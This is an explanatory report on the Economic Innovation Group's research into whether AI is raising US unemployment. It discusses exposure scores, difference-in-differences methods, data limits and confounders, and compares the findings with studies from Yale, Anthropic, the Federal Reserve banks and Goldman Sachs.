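# The Economic Innovation Group's research on AI and jobs, compared with other studies

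## How do researchers measure AI's effect on jobs, and why do they disagree?

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington, DC, has published research since 2025 on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is causing American workers to lose their jobs. Its research director, Nathan Goldschlag, was previously a principal economist at the Census Bureau, where he led research on the economic effects of new technology, according to EIG's podcast episode *AI and Jobs: What Do We Really Know?* (2025).

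Public worry about AI's effect on jobs grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write text and computer code, in November 2022. In EIG's August 2025 study *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found no meaningful sign that AI was destroying jobs. The same year, three Stanford economists reported, based on payroll records, that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The two teams used the same basic method but studied different records and different workers.

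### The usual method

The economist Jed Kolko describes how researchers measure AI's effect on jobs in a 2026 review for Brookings, another Washington think tank. They rank occupations by how strongly AI is likely to affect them, then check whether employment in the high-ranked occupations has changed differently from employment in the rest. The ranking is usually based on AI exposure, a score for the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks.

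Researchers then attach the scores to data on real workers. EIG used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Most of the scores don't use the CPS's list of occupations, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag had to convert them, usually by averaging the scores of all the occupations that fall under a single CPS code. They then sorted occupations into five equal groups, called exposure quintiles, with the fifth being the most exposed.

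A difference-in-differences comparison estimates AI's effect by comparing how much unemployment changed in more and less exposed groups. Suppose unemployment rises from 2% to 3% in the most exposed quintile and from 6% to 6.5% in the least exposed. The rises are 1 and 0.5 percentage points, so the estimated effect is the difference, 0.5 points. Comparing changes accounts for the groups' different starting points, which matters because exposed workers are better educated and better paid than others and have always had lower unemployment. But the estimate assumes that, without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

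### Four ways to score an occupation

EIG used five scores from four papers. Most of the scoring draws on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities involved in about 900 occupations.

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the score that EIG relied on most. They describe the method again in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). About 2,000 online gig workers judged how closely each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation, language modeling and video games, relates to each of 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ratings across the ten applications. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and important each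 one is in the job. Genetic counselors and financial examiners score near the top, and dancers and construction helpers near the bottom. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the links between AI and abilities come from the gig workers' general impressions, which may oversimplify what a job requires.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, worked with tasks instead of abilities, 19,265 of them. For each task they asked whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. People answered the question, and so, separately, did OpenAI's model GPT-4, which is why this one paper yields two of EIG's five scores. Each task falls into one of four classes:

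- E0: little or no time saved
- E1: time halved by a language model alone
- E2: time halved only with additional software built on the model
- E3: time halved only with the ability to handle images

The score the team preferred, called beta, counts the first kind of saving in full and the others at half:

beta = (E1 + 0.5 × (E2 + E3)) / all tasks

For example, in an occupation with 20 tasks, a language model alone might halve the time for 6, need added software to halve it for another 8, and save no time on the last 6. Tasks that need added software count half, so the occupation's score is (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5.

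The half-weight is a judgment about how much to count software that a firm has yet to buy or build. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which re-estimates the index, notes that the weight is "not an empirical quantity". The occupation above would score 0.3 with a weight of zero and 0.7 with a weight of one. According to the human ratings, only 3% of workers are in jobs with over half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With added software and other generative models, the share rises to as much as 49%.

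Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang followed a similar procedure with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and left out the image category. They also separated an occupation's core tasks from its supplementary ones. EIG used the version based on core tasks, reasoning that AI is more likely to replace a worker when it can do the central part of the job. Michael Webb matched verb-noun pairs in AI patents with those in job descriptions instead of using raters. An occupation scores high on his measure when inventors have patented a lot of AI that does what its workers do, so the measure excludes advances that nobody patented.

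A job with a high exposure score is not necessarily in danger. Eloundou and colleagues state that their score does not separate AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, and neither does the Felten score. An accountant who uses AI to do twice as much work can have the same score as one who loses her job to it.

Studies differ on how much the choice of exposure score matters. Eloundou and colleagues found their scores broadly in line with older measures, which together with wages explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their own scores. Later studies found less agreement. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) review a study by Morgan Frank and co-authors, which found that a decade's worth of scores correlated only weakly, some of them negatively, and that none predicted unemployment risk well by itself. They also describe an attempt to repeat the Eloundou ratings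 with three newer models and the same rubric. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that a language model's rating should not count as a valid measurement unless outside evidence supports it.

A poor score can make a real effect look smaller than it is. If the top quintile contains many occupations that AI has barely touched, including them in the average can hide the effect on the others. EIG's results were broadly similar under all five scores, so it is unlikely that one odd ranking produced them. That similarity is weaker evidence against a flaw that the scores share, and all five rely on ratings or patents from 2023 or earlier.

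### Exposure is not usage

Some studies instead rank occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, as recorded in surveys or chatbot logs. The two rankings differ. Kolko notes, for example, that several clerical and office administration jobs rank high on exposure but low on current usage. A study based on exposure puts those clerks in the affected group, while one based on usage may put them in the comparison group. If it does, and clerical employment then falls for any reason, the two studies' estimates of AI's effect will move in opposite directions.

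Neither ranking is clearly better. Ranking jobs by AI usage more closely reflects what is happening in workplaces, but heavy use may mean that AI is helping people do more, and usage patterns shift as the tools change. Ranking jobs by exposure identifies those that AI could affect even if nobody in them uses it yet, but it also includes many that AI may never affect.

### What the employment data can show

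The CPS is public, represents the whole country, and covers people with and without jobs. Its main limit is its sample, which Kolko notes is too small for much analysis of narrow age groups within each exposure quintile. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, adds that response rates have fallen over the past decade and that the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. The CPS also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation and therefore no exposure score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag estimate that such people make up under 1% of workers aged 22 to 27.

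Payroll records solve the size problem. The Stanford team used data from the payroll company ADP, with enough detail on age and occupation to follow groups such as software developers in their early twenties. But ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, and a payroll record ends when a worker leaves, so it does not show whether she is unemployed, studying or working somewhere else. Government wage records can follow people from one employer to the next, but Beech points out that they arrive four to six months late and include workers' industry but not their occupation.

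Job postings appear daily and can show a change in demand before employment changes, but they measure hiring only indirectly. Firms fill many jobs through referrals and internal promotion, and in one 2024 analysis that Beech cites, 18% to 22% of online listings were "ghost jobs" that the employer never meant to fill.

A more direct approach is to survey firms about how AI changed their headcount, which the Census Bureau has done twice. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of answers were that AI had increased the firm's employment, 2.6% that it had decreased it, and 94.6% that nothing had changed. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. Because the surveys count firms rather than jobs, a shop that cuts one job counts as much as a bank that cuts a thousand. The results also depend on managers knowing what they would have done without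 AI and answering candidly. Kolko is wary of company statements because executives would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

### Other changes that can look like AI

Even better data would not settle what caused a change in employment. Comparing workers who are exposed to AI with those who aren't gives misleading results when something other than AI affects one group more during the same years. This problem is called confounding, and an unusual number of such events happened in the years around ChatGPT's release.

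If employers took on too many people in AI-exposed occupations during the pandemic hiring boom of 2021 and later cut back, employment in those occupations would fall with or without AI. Rising interest rates could also have reduced hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that date the downturn in exposed hiring to the months in between. A chart that begins in November 2022 would leave out the start of that slowdown and make it look like an effect of AI.

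The effect of remote work is harder to separate from AI's, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the same jobs that have high AI exposure scores. According to SIEPR, working remotely can slow on-the-job learning, which makes beginners less worth hiring, and there is evidence that employers in remote-friendly occupations have tended to prefer experienced staff since the pandemic. In employment data, this shift looks much like AI taking over junior work.

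Confounding can also hide an effect. Kolko mentions that occupations also differ in their exposure to tariffs and their reliance on immigrant workers. If tariffs raised unemployment among factory workers, who have low AI exposure, office workers would seem to be doing well by comparison even if AI had cost some of them their jobs. Confounding is therefore as much a problem for studies that find no effect as for studies that find harm. Eckhardt and Goldschlag acknowledge that their own comparisons cannot establish what AI did or did not cause.

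### How many businesses use AI?

Researchers can judge whether a large effect on jobs is plausible by looking at AI adoption, the share of businesses that report using AI. The standard source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag's *How Many Businesses Are Using AI?* (December 2025) reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The question was narrow, so a manufacturer that used a chatbot to write advertisements or organize its tax records could correctly answer no. Goldschlag has nonetheless defended it because he expects most of the productivity gains to come from using AI in production.

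In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI use in any business function, and the share reporting it jumped to 17.3%. Most of that jump came from the change in the question, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Businesses at the time expected adoption to rise by about 4 points within six months. It rose slightly less, to 20.6% by mid-May 2026, according to Census figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It reached 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4.

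An executive order then led the Census Bureau to change the wording again. From October 19, 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new label seems to have made little difference, as the next two readings were 24.2% and, for the two weeks to November 1, 25.0%.

The national figure also averages over large differences between sectors. In early May 2026, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

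Other surveys produce much higher numbers. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ about 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up under 1% and employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm once will give a lower figure than one that counts workers or weights firms by employment. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weights firms by employment within the Bureau's own survey. The estimates below are all from around the end of 2025.

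| What the survey counts | Share | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
| Firms using AI according to their executives, weighted by employment | 78% | Allen |

Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which is still less than half of what executives report. To explain the rest of the gap, Allen suggests that firms answering the Census may still be counting only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI.

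These shares don't measure how much people use AI. Fewer than a third of the workers in the table had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI, but the executives who responded used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

Federal data do not yet let researchers replace exposure scores with a comparison of firms that have adopted AI and firms that have not. The Census Bureau holds both the adoption survey and records that follow individual workers from job to job, but as Beech notes, it has not linked the two.

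## What did the Economic Innovation Group find?

No federal dataset links a firm's use of AI to what happens to its workers, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared occupations and industries to look for AI's effects. Their August 2025 study, *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, contains six tests. Only one of them measures unemployment, because the unemployment rate would miss anyone who lost a job to AI and then retired or changed careers.

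### Unemployment

Unemployment rose less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were putting people out of work. From 2022 to the beginning of 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. It also rose in the three quintiles between them.

A difference-in-differences calculation on those numbers gives 0.30 − 0.94 = −0.64 points. Taken literally, this would mean AI protected exposed workers from unemployment, which EIG does not claim. A more likely explanation is that the labor market was cooling, and a slowdown affects the two groups differently. Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that workers with low AI exposure and adoption are typically more sensitive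 to the business cycle.

The test could therefore miss an effect of AI, and it is better at ruling out a very large effect than a small one. Suppose the slowdown alone would have raised unemployment by 0.94 points among the least exposed workers and by 0.10 points among the most exposed. AI would then account for the other 0.20 points of the most exposed group's increase, and the published figures would be the same.

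### Leaving work or changing occupation

Displaced workers may stop looking for a job, especially if they are close to retirement, so displacement would push up the share of workers leaving the labor force from exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the CPS's follow-up interviews to calculate how likely a worker in each quintile was to have left a year later. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave, and their exit rate had been roughly flat since 2022.

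Other displaced workers might change occupations. The most exposed workers change occupations more often than others, but their rate of doing so had barely changed since mid-2022 and was lower than before the pandemic. An accountant who becomes a budget analyst has changed occupations but is still exposed to AI, so EIG also counted moves to less exposed occupations separately. Those moves became less common from 2019, fell further during the pandemic, and remained well below their 2018 level.

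A low rate of switching is weaker evidence than it seems, because workers can switch only if somebody hires them. Ahn and Carollo found that since large language models arrived, moves between jobs have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among other groups. They interpret this as a sign of weaker demand for those workers. If they are right, AI could reduce switching rather than increase it. But AI cannot explain why moves to less exposed occupations began to decline in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

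### Employment in exposed industries

AI might also reduce employment even if exposed workers keep their jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, and she uses the freed time to do work that a low-skilled colleague used to do. The firm then needs fewer people, but the exposed worker keeps her job.

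This possibility could make the unemployment test misleading. If the low-skilled colleague works in a less exposed occupation, her job loss raises unemployment in the comparison group and makes AI look harmless or even helpful.

To look for such cases, EIG grouped industries by how many AI-exposed workers they employ. If firms were shrinking in this way, employment should have fallen in the most exposed industries, but it had grown steadily since the pandemic. Growth alone doesn't show how many people those industries would have hired without AI. EIG could also run this test with only one of its five exposure scores, the Felten score, because the others had no version for industries.

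The last test concerned the information sector, where about 27% of businesses said in mid-2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 9% of all businesses. If AI was replacing workers anywhere, the sector's heaviest AI users should have been among the first businesses where employment was affected.

The group did find a change in two industries. In publishing, which includes software publishers, 36% of businesses used AI. Employment there surged after the pandemic, then fell and leveled off above its pre-pandemic level but below its 2021–23 trend. In data processing and computing, where 35% used AI, employment grew until 2023, then stopped.

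Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe this as at most a brake on hiring in a few subsectors. They also note that both had expanded quickly just after the pandemic, so companies may have realized they had hired too fast. Total employment in a subsector is not enough to distinguish that explanation from an effect of AI.

### The check across five measures

EIG repeated the tests on workers using the other four exposure scores and found broadly similar trends. For unemployment, it supplemented the charts with an estimate of whether the rate had risen faster for the most exposed workers than for everyone else between 2022–23 and 2024–25.

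In a companion post, *All Quiet on the AI Front*, the Economic Innovation Group reported that three of the five scores showed no statistically significant difference at the 95% confidence level. The other two showed that unemployment had risen faster among the most exposed workers, by about 0.2 points using GPT-4's ratings from the Eloundou paper and about 0.3 points using the Eisfeldt score.

EIG calls these differences "exceedingly modest". If the most exposed group made up a fifth of a labor force of about 170 million, the differences would amount to roughly 70,000 to 100,000 unemployed people.

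Language models produced both scores that showed a rise, while the Eloundou paper's human ratings showed no significant difference, so the result depended partly on who did the rating. This is reason for caution about the two positive results, but it doesn't show that the human ratings are better. The economics writer Noah Smith observes in Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* that one of the two scores is also the main exposure measure in Stanford's payroll study, so the two teams' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest.

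The change of comparison group also matters. The 0.64-point gap in the main result depends heavily on how badly the least exposed workers did, and comparing the most exposed workers with everyone else averages that group with three others. EIG's text does not give the rises for the middle three quintiles, but if each was 0.2 points and all five groups were the same size, the average rise outside the most exposed group would be (0.94 + 3 × 0.2) / 4, or about 0.39 points. The gap would shrink from 0.64 to about 0.09 points with no change for the most exposed workers.

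The wider comparison suggests that exposed workers did about the same as others or slightly worse, although the main result alone could give the impression that they did much better. The wider comparison may also understate any early effect of AI, because its starting period includes 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already raised unemployment that year, the baseline would include part of the increase.

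### Two explanations for finding so little

Eckhardt and Goldschlag consider two reasons why they found no meaningful effect. One is that the exposure scores may poorly identify the workers AI is actually affecting. They think the similar results across five scores are evidence against this, although two of the scores gave slightly different results for unemployment.

The other explanation, which they treat as simpler, is that large effects had not happened yet. Few businesses were using AI in production in mid-2025. Kolko notes in his Brookings review that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because businesses first had to reorganize around them. If so, EIG's result describes an economy that had barely begun to use AI, and it offers little guidance about what happens as adoption rises.

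The authors also cite the first of the Census Bureau's surveys on AI and headcount, which Goldschlag helped analyze while he worked at the Bureau. About 95% of firms that use AI reported no net change in that survey (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*). Under 5% of all businesses said they used AI in production at the start of 2024, so a change in employment at 5% of the users would mean a change at only about one business in 400.

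AI affected tasks much more often than jobs. About 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that in the short and medium term, AI may change how people spend their time at work more than how many people have jobs.

Firms expected more change over the next six months, with 6.5% expecting AI to increase their employment and 6.1% expecting it to reduce it. That would have more than doubled the share reporting any effect, but the share was still only about 5% in the Census data that SIEPR cited in 2026. Managers had overestimated how quickly AI would increase or reduce their employment.

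### What the tests could have missed

Eckhardt and Goldschlag say that their study could not establish cause, so even a clear difference between the groups would have shown only that exposed workers were faring differently from others.

Education is the most obvious explanation, other than AI, for differences between the most and least exposed workers. The authors warn that the education gap between these groups will heavily influence any comparison, but their charts don't adjust for it. A stronger test would compare workers with similar education but different exposure, such as graduates in more and less exposed jobs.

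The study also leaves out unemployed people who have never held a job. Eckhardt and Goldschlag calculate that new entrants to the labor market make up about 10% of the unemployed, or about 0.4% of the labor force when national unemployment is around 4%. That is larger than the 0.30-point rise in the main result. If AI's first effect were to stop firms from hiring beginners, some of the people affected would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

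Classifying unemployed people by their last job causes another problem. A laid-off programmer who drives a delivery van for three months and then loses that job counts as an unemployed driver, so her unemployment is recorded under a less exposed occupation.

The Economic Innovation Group charted young workers and recent graduates separately and found unemployment rising slowly among them, whether or not their occupations were exposed to AI. But the small CPS sample makes those comparisons imprecise. If AI affected only workers in their early twenties, the effect could be large for them and still barely change the average for a whole quintile.

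### The 2026 update

EIG put its data and code online, which allowed others to extend the analysis. According to its list of posts, EIG's own work on AI and jobs in the first half of 2026 turned mostly to young people, with pieces on entry-level jobs in January, young adults in March, and students and recent graduates in May.

In July 2026, SIEPR published new figures for EIG's main result, using EIG's code and the same Felten score. By then, unemployment had risen by almost the same amount in both groups.

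| Rise in unemployment since 2022, in percentage points | EIG, to early 2025 | SIEPR, to 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | 0.30 | 0.77 | +0.47 |
| Least exposed quintile | 0.94 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Gap between them | 0.64 | 0.08 | −0.56 |

SIEPR concludes from the similar rises in unemployment that the labor market was weakening broadly, rather than losing jobs to AI. That is a reasonable reading of the whole period since 2022, but the change between the two sets of figures is less reassuring. The gap closed almost entirely because unemployment kept rising among the most exposed workers while staying flat or falling slightly among the least exposed. If the least exposed usually suffer more in a slowdown, equal rises are also worse for exposed workers than they seem.

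However, two readings are not enough to establish a trend. SIEPR labels its chart "2015–2026 (quarterly)" but does not name the final quarter or say whether any of the earlier data had been revised. Outdoor work such as construction is seasonal, and many of those jobs are in the least exposed group, so comparing a winter quarter with a spring one would distort the change unless both sets of figures are seasonally adjusted. Neither set comes with a margin of error, and the latest gap of 0.08 points is small enough to be sampling noise.

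Other research using CPS data gives some reason to take the narrowing seriously. Ahn and Carollo found that unemployment had risen more among workers with both high AI exposure and high AI adoption than among other groups. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak also reports that unemployment has risen more in more exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Both studies attribute the larger rise to unemployed people taking longer to find work, not to more people losing their jobs. EIG's six tests did not measure how quickly unemployed people find work.

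Even so, the deterioration may not continue. By mid-2026, Ahn and Carollo saw early signs that hiring was recovering for the workers with the highest AI exposure and adoption.

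## Do other studies of the whole workforce agree?

Most studies of the whole US workforce agree with EIG that AI has not caused a large rise in unemployment. They disagree about whether it has caused a small one, partly because they rank occupations differently and partly because only some adjust for workers' age and education.

### The Yale Budget Lab and the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, began tracking AI's effect on jobs in October 2025 with a study by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. They used the CPS to follow the share of workers in each occupation. In a summary for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they reason that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk.

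A common way to measure a change in the mix of occupations is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of workers, counting falls as positive, and halve the total. Suppose 40% of workers are in offices, 30% in shops and 30% in construction, and a few years later the shares are 35%, 31% and 34%. The changes are 5, 1 and 4 points, which add up to 10, so the mix has changed by 5 points. This means 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original shares.

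This kind of measure doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about which jobs AI can do, so a poor exposure score can't hide a change. But a shift in the mix could have many causes. To judge whether the recent shift was unusual, the Yale team compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the change began before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the main cause. Like Kolko, the team adds that earlier technologies took decades to have their full effect on workplaces.

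Large job losses can also leave the mix of jobs almost unchanged. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a November 2026 report which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. If the economy had about 155 million jobs at the start, the white-collar share fell only from about 21% to 20%. The Yale team acknowledges this limit, writing that its method might miss a limited disruption but would detect one across the whole labor market.

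Two of Yale's other tests are closer to EIG's. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and exposed occupations did not account for a growing share of the unemployed. The second test can give a different answer from EIG's, which compares changes in unemployment rates. Suppose unemployment rises from 2% to 3% in an exposed group and from 6% to 9% in an equally large unexposed one. A quarter of the unemployed come from the exposed group both before and after, so Yale's test would show no change. EIG's method would subtract the unexposed group's increase from the exposed group's, giving 1 − 3 = −2 points, which would suggest that exposed workers fared better.

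Yale also examined usage logs from the Claude chatbot and found little correlation between a job's Claude usage and its exposure to AI. Coding dominated the logs. In its October 14, 2026 update, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

The Economic Innovation Group made no historical comparison and had no usage data, but it used five exposure scores and tested whether exposed workers were leaving the labor force or changing occupations, which Yale's tests could miss.

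### Anthropic's measure of what people use AI for

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own study in March 2026. Anthropic sells AI to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI puts people out of work. The study uses public employment data, but its ranking of occupations depends partly on how Anthropic classifies its customers' use of Claude.

The study introduces a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up, according to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude automates count in full, and tasks where it assists a person count half. The researchers weight each task by the time workers spend on it. Someone who spends half her time on tasks that Claude automates, a fifth on tasks where it assists, and the rest on tasks nobody uses it for would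 have a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Most scores are much lower than the theoretical ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, scored zero. The gap between theory and practice helps explain why Yale found so little correlation between exposure and usage. 97% of Claude use is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, but people don't yet use Claude much for many exposed tasks.

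Anthropic then used CPS data to run a difference-in-differences comparison between the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores and the 30% who scored zero. Unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was "indistinguishable from zero".

The researchers estimate that they could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The exposed group is a quarter of the labor force of 170 million, or about 42 million people, so a 1-point rise would mean roughly 425,000 more unemployed. The study is therefore good evidence against something like a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which the researchers say would double the group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. It cannot rule out an effect on about 200,000 people.

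The comparison also shares a weakness with EIG's main test, because a slowdown would probably affect the two groups differently. Just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

### Two studies that link AI to higher unemployment

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame did adjust for differences between workers. They used the same survey as EIG and found that unemployment had risen more in occupations with larger increases in exposure.

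Dominski and Lee asked two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, what percentage of each task AI could do at successive stages of its development. They measured how much exposure rose between pre-ChatGPT software and models that handle text, images and video. Exposure rose by 42 points for writers and 8 for locksmiths in the OpenAI model's ratings. They then compared each occupation's unemployment rate in the winter of 2022–23 with its rate two years later.

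The table shows how many more percentage points unemployment rose for each additional 10 points of exposure, using the OpenAI model's ratings. The 95% margins of error are based on the study's standard errors.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Additional rise in unemployment | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | ±0.35 |
| Workers' age, sex, race, education and region | 0.63 | ±0.47 |
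| The same, plus the types of task in each job | 0.64 | ±0.51 |

The unadjusted estimate, which is the most like EIG's, also shows no clear link between AI and unemployment. The link appears only when Dominski and Lee compare occupations whose workers are similar. Exposed workers' education may have protected them from the slowdown and hidden the harm from AI. Alternatively, something else, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may have hurt occupations with many graduates. Dominski and Lee do not claim that AI caused the rise, and they warn that the true margins of error are probably wider.

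The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI was the main cause of the higher unemployment. Almost all of the additional rise came in the first of the two years. By the end of that year, in the winter of 2023–24, fewer than 5% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production. The fall in employment matches the spread of AI more closely. Each additional 10 points of exposure was associated with 5.6% lower employment over the two years, and most of that fall came in the second year, when more businesses were using AI.

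Dominski and Lee also ran the same analysis on periods before ChatGPT. They found no consistent pattern, which makes it less likely that exposed occupations were continuing an old decline. But that test cannot rule out the effects of a shock that arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT, such as the rise in interest rates. They note that many earlier studies had found limited or no effects of AI on the labor market, including a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that used Danish data.

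*Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?* (Ozkan and Sullivan, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in August 2025, also points toward harm. It compared the change in each occupational group's unemployment rate between 2022 and 2025 with the group's AI exposure and with its AI usage, taken from a survey of workers. Pringle (2025), in *The professions trying to get ahead with AI are those most likely*, reports a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match.

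Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest exposure, at about 80%, and the highest usage, at 45%. Reason's *No, These New Studies Don't Show an AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Coming* (2025) reports that their unemployment rate also rose the most, by 1.2 percentage points. Personal services had the lowest exposure and usage, and unemployment there rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The St. Louis study treats technology workers as a separate group, while EIG's top quintile combines them with other exposed workers, such as financial examiners. A slump in technology therefore affects EIG's average less, but it can strongly affect the St. Louis study's correlation across a small number of occupational groups. The starting year also matters. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that technology companies had made record profits during the pandemic, so some of the later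 rise in unemployment may be a return to normal. Ozkan and Sullivan stressed that they had found "correlation, not causation", as CFO Brew (2025) reported.

### How much of the hiring slowdown is due to AI?

In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond asked why unemployment had risen. Like Kaymak at the Cleveland Fed, they found that unemployed people were taking longer to find work. The share finding a job each month had fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI.

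In a follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. They conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one. AI's contribution could be well under half, because whatever slowed hiring for less exposed workers probably slowed it for exposed workers too.

The November 2026 report on white-collar jobs also emphasizes hiring. Its authors, at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, calculate that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing at its 2005–19 pace. They say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect. Irwin and Brown note that the authors mention interest rates and the end of the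 pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

### Goldman Sachs's forecast and its estimates of current losses

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has published a forecast of how many workers AI will eventually displace and estimates of current job losses from AI. The forecast depends on assumptions about which work AI will take over and how quickly businesses will adopt it. In 2025 the bank expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of US workers and unemployment to rise temporarily by about half a percentage point. The rise is much smaller than the share of workers displaced because the forecast spreads displacement over many years and assumes that most of those workers find other jobs.

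Goldman raised the forecast to over 9% in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics research team, said this meant about 15 million workers over the coming decade, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). He does not expect the losses to be steady. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for recessions.

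Goldman estimates current losses by measuring how far AI has slowed employment growth in the industries it affects most, then subtracting jobs that AI has helped create. This net figure includes jobs that employers never filled as well as layoffs. The estimate fell from about 16,000 jobs a month in April 2026 to about 11,000 by the end of May, mainly because construction companies were hiring people to build data centers, as Lichtenberg explains in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026). Data center construction was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. Those jobs reduce the national loss, but they do little for a graphic designer who cannot find work, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

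In the most recent monthly estimate, from August 2026, Goldman again put the net loss at about 16,000 jobs a month, this time as an average over the previous year, according to Sina's *高盛研究发现：人工智能目前每月造成美国流失 16000 个工作岗位* (2026). Because the August figure is a yearly average, it does not necessarily mean that losses had sped up since May.

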